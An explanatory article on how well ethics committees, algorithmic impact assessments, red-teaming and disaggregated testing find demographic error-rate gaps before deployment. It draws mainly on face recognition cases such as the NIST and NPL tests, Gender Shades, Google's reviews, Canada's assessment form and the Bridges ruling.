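# Whether ethics review, impact assessment and red-teaming find demographic performance gaps before an AI system is deployed

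## What a demographic performance gap is, and how people look for one before deployment

A demographic performance gap is a difference in a system's error rate between groups of people defined by sex, age, ethnicity or a similar trait. A system can work well on average and still fail one group many times as often as another. Speech recognisers, medical tools and language models can all have such gaps. Face recognition has an unusually detailed public record of them because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has reported demographic effects in face recognition algorithms since 2017. Before deployment, people look for gaps in four main ways: a committee reviews the proposal, someone writes an impact assessment, a team tries to make the system fail, or testers measure error rates separately for each group. Any of these methods can go wrong at the start if people don't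 specify which error they mean.

### Two errors and a threshold

A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to get a similarity score. The face-match threshold is the score above which the system reports a match. A false positive occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's benchmarks, Grother (2026) describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

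In one-to-one verification, the system checks whether someone is a particular person, such as whether the person at a passport gate is the person in the passport. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of two different people that the system wrongly calls the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that the system fails to match.

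One-to-many search looks for an unidentified face in a database. British police run about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that system. Among searches for people who are in the database, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share that return the right person. Among searches for people who are not in the database, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share that return anyone.

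A tiny FMR can become a large FPIR because each search gives the system many chances to be wrong. If a search is simply N separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. With an FMR of one in a million and 180,000 photographs, that chance is about 16%. For a group whose FMR is ten times higher, searched against photographs of the same group, it is about 83%. The formula is only a guide. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running page of results, warns that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so their gaps need a separate test.

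The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute, ran such a test on the algorithm that police use for those custody photographs. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

| Face-match threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White men |
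|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The kind of gap a test finds also depends on the threshold, so the question of whether an algorithm is biased can have a different answer at each setting. At 0.90, the NPL test produced no false positives, but the system found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of White subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. At 0.80, all three rates were within a percentage point of 99%, and the gap was in false positives instead.

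Police can also search without a threshold and ask for, say, the 50 closest faces. Every search then returns candidates, whether or not the person is in the database, so the FPIR is 100% for every group. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's large study of demographic effects, point out that the human reviewer's ability to reject the wrong faces is what matters in that case.

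### What an average hides

Suppose that a system has an error rate of 1% for 90% of its users and 10% for the other 10%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. A buyer who sees only that figure would probably be satisfied, and couldn't tell from it that one user in ten faces ten times the risk of error that the others do. A smaller group's errors would affect the average even less.

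The NPL figures show the same thing in a real system, even though the test subjects were fairly evenly spread across groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR was 2.7%, but the rate ranged from 0.0% for White men to 9.9% for Black women. Splitting the results by ethnicity alone would still have hidden the difference between Black women, at 9.9%, and Black men, at 0.4%, because the combined rate for Black subjects was 5.5%.

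Giving each group its own threshold in the analysis can also hide a gap, though less obviously. Grother and colleagues complained that most academic studies fix the false positive rate and compare only false negatives. Nearly all working systems apply one threshold to everyone, so that method hides the false positive gap that people will encounter. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends a single global threshold, with separate false match and false non-match rates for each group.

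Group rates can be compared by their difference (the highest minus the lowest) or their ratio (the highest divided by the lowest), and the two can leave opposite impressions. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade body, gives its reading of the evidence. One algorithm it discusses has a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for White men. The association stresses that both rates are at or below 0.1%. The difference is only 0.09 percentage points, but over a million comparisons of different people, the higher rate produces about 1,000 false matches and the lower rate about 100.

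In the NPL table, the two measures move in opposite directions between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75. The difference between Black women and White men shrinks from 63 percentage points to 37, while the ratio grows from about 9 to about 24. A vendor and a critic could therefore truthfully make opposite claims about whether raising the threshold narrowed the gap. At 0.80 the difference is under 10 points, and the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

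Ratios also become unreliable when the lower rate is close to zero. NPL's FPIR at 0.80 was 0.04% for White subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, a ratio of nearly 140. But the standard error on the 0.04% is as large as the figure itself, so a slightly different set of photographs could have given a very different ratio. The direction of the gap is not in doubt, but I would not rely on the 140. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested two proposed fairness scores, one based on differences and the other on ratios, on 126 algorithms. They found both hard to interpret at the error rates that occur in practice.

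A system with a small gap can still perform badly. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked language models that accept images to judge whether two faces matched. On one inequality score, a model that performed near chance came out fairer than the most accurate model in the study because it performed badly for everyone. Evaluations therefore need to report the rates for each group alongside any summary of them.

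In 2019 Grother and colleagues ran 189 face recognition algorithms on 18 million government photographs and found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. The most accurate algorithms had smaller gaps, and a few search algorithms had no detectable false positive gap. Accuracy has improved a great deal since, but Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persisted in NIST's September results. One algorithm in Grother's talk, at a single threshold, falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of young men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system had a false match rate 8.7 times higher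 for the worst-off ethnic group than for the best-off, and 2.5 times higher for women than for men. The ratio between ethnic groups changed from 8.7 to 15.7 under a different cut-off for duplicates, which is another reason to treat such ratios as rough.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made group-by-group testing widely known. It tested commercial software that labels the person in a photograph as female or male, which is a different task from face recognition. The study first examined two existing test sets and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A classifier could therefore score well on either set while failing on darker-skinned people.

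The researchers built their own dataset from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the balance of men and women in parliament and for a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

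| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but more than 60% of each product's errors. The Face++ row shows why the researchers broke results down by sex and skin type together. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on any other group, and almost all its errors on darker faces were errors on women. Its error rates by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, hide that difference and suggest a problem with dark skin in general.

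The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, which could have explained the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the range of skin types was widest. Darker women again had the highest error rates, from 23.8% to 36.0%. This mostly rules out photo quality as the explanation, but it doesn't establish the cause. The researchers suggested that darker skin might be a proxy for facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

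The results provide little direct evidence about face recognition. A gender classifier sorts a single image into one of two classes that its developers built in, whereas a recognition algorithm compares two images without any built-in information about particular people. Grother and colleagues noted that people had widely cited gender-classification studies as evidence against face recognition, although the studies "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms". The method and the warning about averages still apply to face recognition. Publication also affected the products, since the audited companies' error rates later fell.

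### What a performance gap is not

A system can select groups at different rates without having a performance gap. *Fairness Under Cover* (2024) distinguishes demographic parity, where a system selects the same share of every group, from equalised odds, where it performs equally well for every group. For example, a screening tool might be wrong about 10% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in every group. If half of one group and a fifth of another are qualified, the tool selects 50% of the first group and 26% of the second. That difference may be unjust for other reasons, but there is no gap in error rates to detect.

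Stereotyped output is also different from a performance gap. Buolamwini and Gebru recall an older language tool that completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The completion is objectionable, but it is not a wrong answer about an identifiable person, so it does not by itself provide an error rate for women to compare with the rate for men.

Finally, a performance gap can be confused with unequal use of an accurate tool. If police search for the faces of one group more often, that group bears more of the consequences even when the algorithm performs equally well for everyone, and an error-rate test would not detect this. In NPL's calculations, White men made up 13% of the top-ranked wrong candidates when there were equal numbers of searches from each group and no threshold. Their share rose to 47% when the searches followed the make-up of police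 arrests, with the same algorithm and database. NPL concluded that who is searched for can affect equity more than bias in the algorithm does.

### Four checks and what counts as detection

In an ethics review, a committee or reviewer judges a proposed system, mainly from documents and discussion. Reviewers can ask whether anyone has measured error rates by group, but they rarely run the system themselves.

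An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured document, written before a system is used, that describes whom the system may harm, how, and what its owners will do about it. British public bodies write a related document, called an equality impact assessment, about how a policy or tool may affect people with legally protected characteristics. Either document may contain test results, or only a statement that they are needed.

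Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to discover the ways it can fail. A red team might find that a face recognition system confuses two sisters, or that a chatbot misreads a dialect. Someone still has to measure how often the failure happens in each group to show whether there is a demographic performance gap.

Disaggregated testing looks for a performance gap directly, by measuring error rates separately for each group instead of reporting one average. It needs a working system and test data with group labels and enough people in each group to detect a real gap.

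The four can be compared by a common standard, under which a check has detected a gap if it identifies the group, the type of error and the gap's approximate size before deployment. Grother and colleagues similarly advise reporting the group with the elevated failure rate, the kind of error and the threshold.

Each part of the standard rules out a kind of vague warning. "The system may be less accurate for minorities" doesn't name a group that anyone could test, and guessing the group from past scandals is risky. Grother and colleagues found that several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. Öztürk and colleagues found that White people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models they analysed on one test set. The type of error matters because different errors cause different harms. Howard and colleagues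 point out that in policing, a false positive can lead to a wrongful arrest, while a false negative leaves a suspect at large. Without an approximate size, nobody can tell whether a gap calls for a different threshold, a different product or no action.

The standard also requires that the gap be found before deployment. Gender Shades identified the group, the error and the size, but the products were already on sale, so it does not count. None of the three companies had published results on existing gender-classification benchmarks in its product documentation.

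## Ethics review: what a committee can find from documents and discussion

An ethics review can start much earlier than the Gender Shades tests did, sometimes before anyone has collected data or written code. At that stage, the reviewers can still change what the developers build, but they usually have no working system to test and no error rates to examine.

### How a review runs

What triggers an ethics review determines which systems get one. At Stanford University, the trigger is a grant application. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the university's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which covers every proposal that a large AI funding programme there wants to support. The programme releases no money until the review is complete. Stanford's existing committees for protecting research participants could not do this job, because under federal rules they should not consider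 the long-range effects of applying research.

Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme, also reviewed the ethics of every proposal considered for funding. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues and gave further detail only if they declared one. Two or more outside experts then screened most proposals, and serious or complex cases received a deeper assessment. An applicant who had never thought about error rates for different groups would not have declared them as an issue, so finding a gap would have depended on the outside experts. Some police forces, including Essex, also consult ethics committees.

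Any Google employee can request a review, and reviewers also look through planned products, research and customer deals for risky projects, according to the company's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020).

Stanford's panel drew its members from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from outside it. The panel had no community representatives in its first year, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. Google's central team includes engineers, social scientists, lawyers and human rights specialists. Google Cloud, which sells to other businesses, has its own committees. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes one made up of four senior executives, who must all agree before a custom AI deal can go ahead.

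The Stanford panel reads the grant proposal and a statement of one to several pages. In the statement, the researchers describe the risks to society, groups within it and the rest of the world, and then the design decisions that will reduce those risks. One question in the instructions is who is missing from the training and test data. An example in the instructions is a health algorithm that might be biased against Black people. Its developers could promise to audit it and explain how they would collect the data to do so.

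Reviewers can usually ask for more than documents. *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page outline from Google, lists technical evaluations, such as checks for unfair bias, among the steps reviewers can recommend. Managers sign off on the agreed changes, which become part of the development plan, and a council of senior executives can stop a project. Stanford's panel can approve a proposal, return it with comments, ask for a meeting or, rarely, recommend rejection, but the funding programme makes the final decision.

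### Why a committee has to order a test

A reviewer who learns that a face recognition system's training photographs come mostly from one country can reasonably suspect a performance gap. But the reviewer can't tell from the proposal whether the false positive rate for Black women is 0.1% or 10%. It may not even be clear which group is worse off, because several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern for East Asian faces. To establish the group, the type of error and the size of the gap, the committee needs measured error rates.

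To detect gaps, a committee therefore needs to order a test and refuse approval until it receives the results. If the condition is only that "the team will test for bias", the team can launch first and test later, on whichever groups it likes. A police ethics committee could instead forbid operational searches until it receives the true-positive and false-positive identification rates for each combination of sex and ethnicity, measured at the face-match threshold that officers will use.

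Combinations of ethnicity and sex matter because, as in the NPL test, results by ethnicity alone can hide a much higher rate for Black women than for Black men. The committee should also decide before testing which results would lead to a higher threshold, a different product or a refusal. Otherwise the developer can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

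In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. Panellists scored their concern about each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed the most worrying ones and sent written comments to the researchers. The panel asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals. It eventually supported all 41, judging that the researchers had suitable plans for reducing the risks.

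Some of those plans included testing across groups. One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students learning for longer. The panel worried that the software might concentrate on the students who were easiest to retain, at the expense of poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whose data the team would use. The team promised to test the system with diverse groups and to consult experts in educational equity. Another team was building models to interpret satellite and other remote sensing data. It had already noted that its models might work less well in some parts of the world, and it committed to testing them globally, especially in Africa.

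These are good examples of what a committee can do early on. But the panel had nothing to measure yet, so it approved both projects based on a promise. Finding out whether either system had a performance gap would depend on tests done after approval.

In the 35 seed proposals, the researchers most often raised representativeness, meaning who was included in the data or among the users (18 proposals). Panellists most often raised harms to particular groups (11 proposals, against seven in the researchers' own statements). In 26 of the 35 proposals, panellists identified at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned. In one statement, the researchers acknowledged that a face recognition system could make mistakes and proposed letting users report them, but did not discuss whether the system would misidentify some groups more often.

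Only 23 of the 35 seed projects responded to the survey, but all the respondents were willing to go through the review process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. The evidence for actual changes is weaker. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made. One researcher in medicine wanted the panel to "tell us how big the issues really are", which a panel can't do without measurements.

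By late 2024 the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to a submission from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), written largely by people who run the ESR. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of projects. A warning that common can't do much to identify which systems have gaps. Suppose half of all projects would turn out to have a gap, and reviewers raised bias in every one of those. Out of 100 projects, they would warn about 80, of which 50 would have a gap. Even though these reviewers never missed a gap, a warning would raise the probability of one only from 50% to about 63%. The submission doesn't include how many teams ran the tests they had promised, or what they found.

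### Google's celebrity recognition service

In 2018 Google's executive council backed Google Cloud's proposal not to sell general-purpose face recognition, and advised the division to look for narrower uses. Media companies wanted software that could find celebrities in their film libraries. Google put a product for this through several internal reviews and, during development, commissioned the nonprofit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess its effects on human rights. The council approved the service, and Google launched it in October 2019.

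BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) deals mainly with consent, privacy and misuse. For example, BSR asked who counts as a celebrity and whether children might end up in the database. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) lists the recommendations that Google adopted before launch. Google limited the service to professionally filmed material and to vetted customers in entertainment, media and sport. It also restricted the database to people whose main profession involves voluntarily being in the public eye, and let them opt out.

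An error-rate test would not have led anyone to propose these changes. Some could still affect errors, because the service runs a one-to-many search and a smaller database gives it fewer chances to return the wrong person. If the search behaves like a series of separate comparisons and false matches are rare, halving the database roughly halves the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for every group, so if one group's rate was ten times another's, it would still be about ten times as high.

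Google funded the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR warned that a celebrity recognition product might identify some people more accurately than others, for instance by race, but did not specify a race, a type of error or the size of any gap. It did not look for a performance gap or review performance data, which went through a separate process.

Google states that it "conducted extensive fairness testing" as part of the review, but it doesn't describe the photographs, groups or threshold used, or report the results. A false negative in this service would leave an actor out of a film library's index, and a false positive would label the actor with someone else's name. Google gives no rate for either error. In their accounts of the review, Google and BSR don't say what the reviewers asked the testers to measure, whether the tests found a gap by skin tone, or what caused any gap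 they found. The testers may have found a gap and fixed it, but outsiders can't count the review as a known case of detection or as evidence that there was no gap.

In another Google case, an employee happened to try the company's Cloud Vision service in 2019, and it assigned the wrong gender to the employee's own photograph, according to Synced's *A Look at Google's Efforts to Earn Public Trust Through ML Fairness* (2020). The Cloud Vision team started a review, and in 2020 Google removed gender labels from the service. Customers could already use the service when the employee found the error, and one wrong label isn't a measured gap. The reviewers could still ask whether the software should guess anyone's gender at all, which a tester comparing error rates might never have asked.

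### How far to rely on a review

The best argument for ethics review is that it can happen early, when a project is still easy to change. A committee that meets before data collection can ask for more people from a neglected group, a different sensor or a narrower task. One Stanford researcher told interviewers that the panel's comments might have changed the project, but that they concerned data the researcher had already collected.

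Reviewers can also reject a proposed use without waiting for error rates. In 2019 a Google Cloud committee reviewed products for judging people's creditworthiness and concluded that one built with the technology and data of the time could have unequal effects by gender and race. Google later paused its custom work on such products. It also hoped that AI might one day widen access to credit. The pause may well have prevented harm, but without measurements it is hard to know whether a rejected product would have been worse than the methods lenders already used.

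Hasan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, distinguish an ethical risk assessment from a narrower technical assessment of bias, and argue that each depends on the other. They work for a consultancy that does such assessments, but I think they are right, because testers need someone to decide which groups and errors matter, and a committee needs the testers' figures.

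The main weakness of review is that it depends on the developer's evidence. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), grant applicants have little incentive to report possible harms, because funders' criteria tend to emphasise benefits. Early applicants to Stanford's ESR named risks but argued that they were unlikely, so the ESR began to require a plan for reducing the risks. Panellists also raised risks that applicants hadn't named, but they could add only concerns, and any data still came from the applicants.

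An outside reviewer doesn't solve this problem if they never see the test results. In the celebrity recognition review, BSR had some independence but no performance data, while Google controlled the testing. Google's product fairness team looks for both new and known problems, but it is part of the company. A stronger arrangement would give the outside reviewer the results for each demographic group, or the money and access to commission a separate test.

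Many committees also can only advise, or they answer to the people whose projects they review. Google's executives make the hardest decisions, and the company can rewrite the principles that its reviewers apply. In 2025 it replaced an explicit commitment not to pursue surveillance technology that violates international norms with a looser promise of due diligence. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises that promise as almost meaningless. An advisory committee can still have influence if work can't start without its opinion, as at Stanford, where researchers had to complete the review to get their funding.

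That influence may not last after the decision. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed papers that reviewers for a major AI conference had flagged for ethical concerns and that were rejected or withdrawn. Of the 446 it found that had later been resubmitted or published elsewhere, 217 showed no visible change in response to the concern, 153 had mainly changed the wording, and only 76 (17%) had changed the methods or procedures in question. A closer reading of 25 cases found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection.

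The study covered conference papers rather than products, and the concerns went well beyond performance gaps. It also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of review. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a promise that nobody will check. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that approval in advance can become a box-ticking exercise and that committees should also review completed research. For an AI system, that could mean reporting error rates from actual use to the committee. This would be too late to find gaps before deployment, but the committee would learn whether its earlier judgement had been right.

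### Questions for a reviewer to ask

Tracy Frey, who ran responsible AI at Google Cloud, suggested in GCP Podcast's *Responsible AI with Craig Wiley and Tracy Frey* starting by asking what the data is missing and what it is hiding. Reviewers should ask the same about test results. In 2021 Google reported that DermAssist, its tool for identifying skin conditions, had performed well across self-reported ethnicities in initial experiments. Google had already launched DermAssist but said it needed more work to understand the tool's performance on the darkest and lightest skin. A reviewer who asked only about ethnicity would have heard that the tool performed well and could have missed the uncertainty about skin tone.

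| Question | An answer that should not satisfy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whom might the system fail, and what happens to them? | "It may be less accurate for minorities." | A group that someone can test, and the consequence of each type of error |
| What are the error rates for each group at the threshold you will use? | "It is 99% accurate." | Everything that an average can hide |
| Which groups have you not tested? | "It works well across ethnicities." | Other traits, such as skin tone, age and sex, and combinations of them |
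| Who ran the test, and on whose data? | "We did extensive fairness testing." | The tester, the test set and the results |
| What result would stop the launch? | "We would take any bias seriously." | A limit agreed before anyone sees the figures |
| What can't you do until we have the results? | "We are committed to testing with diverse groups." | A deadline, and a consequence for missing it |
| Does the product need this feature? | "Customers expect it." | A reason to accept the errors at all |
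| What changes would bring you back to us? | "The committee has already approved it." | A new test when the model, threshold, database or users change |

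## Impact assessment: when a form leads to a measurement and when it does not

In an algorithmic impact assessment, every project is given the same questions and someone in the organisation must answer them in writing, whereas an ethics committee has to think of its own questions and press for answers. The wording of the questions matters, because a team can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it has a process for testing bias and still not know its system's error rate for women.

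### The questions on Canada's form

Canadian federal departments must complete an impact assessment before they use an automated system to make, or help make, an administrative decision about someone. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and then publish the second version.

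The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024) gives the wording officials drafted for the form's 2025 revision. One question requires the department to state whether it has assessed, or will assess, how the system performs for people who differ in traits such as gender, age, race and disability. If it has, it must report whether it found differences, describe them and explain what it did about them. If it hasn't, it must explain why. Several other questions concern bias but don't require performance results.

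| Subject of the question | What the answer establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance for different groups | Whether the department found a difference, in its own words | The type of error, the threshold and the number of people tested |
| Whether the data represent the people served | "Yes", "no" or "unsure", with an explanation | Whether the system works equally well for all of them |
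| A documented process for testing data for bias | Whether a process exists | What anyone found by using it |
| Protected characteristics, and proxies for them | Whether the system uses the former, and whether anyone looked for the latter | How often the system is wrong |
| The effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone | How serious the department thinks it would be | How often it happens, and to whom |

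Only the question about performance could produce an answer that identifies the group, the type of error and the approximate size of the gap. But a department could answer it with "slightly less accurate for some older clients" and do nothing more. At the design stage, it can also simply promise to test. The second round helps because the department must answer the same question again once there is a system to test.

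The question about representative data is of limited help for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of a service's users, a perfectly representative test set of 1,000 people will include only 20 of them.

### From answers to an impact level

The scored risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total, and the scored mitigation questions up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

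The score roughly estimates how much harm the system could do, not how unequal its errors are. People who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. For a mitigation question, this sensibly gives the department no credit, but for a risk question, it scores an unknown risk as low.

The impact level affects who checks the department's work more than what the department must test. The requirements below come from a draft of the latest revision, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

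| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes to test data and model for bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

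The bias-testing rule applies at every level. It requires departments to develop "processes" for testing but doesn't specify the groups, the error measure, the sample size or the largest acceptable gap. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the bias measures applied to data but not to models, and the government extended them to models in April 2023.

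Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages, ethnicities and so on. The draft recommends data broken down by gender and other traits, and departments without such data must identify what is missing. An analyst could use this step to ask for error rates by group, but could also complete it just by discussing who might be affected.

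Reviewers should receive evidence of bias testing on both the data and the model, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. They check the department's answers against that evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs". A good reviewer could therefore notice that a department answered "yes" without any test results to support it, but might not notice errors in results that the department did provide.

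Good procedures on paper can exempt a department's system from these checks. Suppose a system scores 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the deduction reduces the score to 40.8, or 24%. The system then drops to Level I and no longer needs an outside reviewer or a Gender-based Analysis Plus.

### Two completed assessments

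Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that predicts whether recalculating a person's unemployment benefit would raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department generates about 300,000 of these recalculations a year and wanted to close the ones that would make no difference to the claimant. The assessment rated the system Level I.

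The only performance figure in the assessment is that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". The department recognised that the worst error would be to label a claim "no change" when the person was owed more money, but it gave no rate for that error, overall or by group. The department earned two points for having a documented process to test datasets for bias, although it had not published the process or carried out a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data. When asked why the system would have little effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, it replied that the model would reduce the backlog, in a paragraph it also used to answer five other questions.

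The department was using an older form, which did not include the question about performance for different groups. It planned random manual checks of claims that the model predicted would stay the same. Officers could use those checks to count how often the model wrongly closed claims from women and men, or from people of different ages, but they would have these missing error rates only after the system was in use.

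The second system is closer to the main example. Canada's passport programme has used face recognition since 2010 to compare applicants' photographs with those from earlier applications. The immigration department released its assessment of the system on 20 August 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*, a public summary, reports that the system has little to no effect on people's rights, health or economic interests because it doesn't make the final decision. It adds that a Gender-based Analysis Plus found the algorithm "very accurate for the groups it was tested on", with no unfair treatment by gender or age.

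Readers of the summary can't tell which groups those were. It contains no error rates or threshold and doesn't mention ethnicity, where the false positive gaps in NIST's tests were often largest. An officer's review doesn't remove a gap. If the system wrongly flags one group ten times as often as another, people in that group will face needless manual checks ten times as often, even if the officers catch every mistake.

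Outsiders have had few completed forms to study. Departments had published only 18 when The Conversation ran *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, five years after Canada introduced the requirement.

### The Bridges ruling

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered how much a public body must find out before it relies on an assessment. South Wales Police had used live face recognition in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force and won on three grounds: the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, and the force had not complied with the public sector equality duty. That duty requires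 British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality.

The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, but it had never checked, itself or through anyone independent, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. A witness from the manufacturer, NEC, told the court that the training data included roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. NEC would not disclose the details, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this might be understandable but held that the force could not delegate its own legal duty to its supplier.

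The Court of Appeal rejected a lower court's finding that the force's approach was adequate. The lower court had relied partly on the fact that nobody had given the force a particular reason to suspect the software in 2017. But the equality duty requires a public body to take reasonable steps to find out what it doesn't yet know about a policy's effects, because if the duty applied only to bodies that already suspected a problem, they could avoid it by not looking.

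The force also relied on an officer's analysis of 290 alerts. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 (66%) were false, as were 84 of the 102 for women (82%). These percentages are shares of alerts, not of everyone who walked past. To calculate how often the system wrongly flagged passers-by of each sex, the officer would have needed to know how many men and women had walked past, and the force had deleted that information almost immediately. If 10,000 of each had passed, the system would have wrongly flagged 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women. If 12,000 men and 4,000 women had passed, it would have wrongly flagged 1.0% of men and 2.1% of women.

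The judges did not accept that having an officer check each alert was enough, since people also make mistakes identifying faces. The Canadian passport assessment relies on an argument similar to the one they rejected, although the British ruling doesn't apply in Canada.

The court found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased, and it did not prescribe a test, a sample size or an acceptable gap. Police forces, including Essex, have since had to write their equality impact assessments with this ruling in mind.

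### What the European Union and the United States require

Under the European Union's AI Act, public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They don't have to measure error rates, so a police force could list ethnic minorities as being at risk of misidentification and complete the assessment without reporting an error rate for any of them.

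The Act demands more of providers, the companies that build high-risk systems. They must examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases, and their technical documentation must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is intended to be used on. A buyer looking for a performance gap should therefore ask for those figures before starting its own assessment. Deman (2026), in a thesis on how well the Act deals with algorithmic bias, names five articles as most central to the problem. They cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and the right to an explanation, but not the fundamental rights impact assessment.

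Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. But a part of the Act that has applied since February 2025 requires police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using live face recognition in public places.

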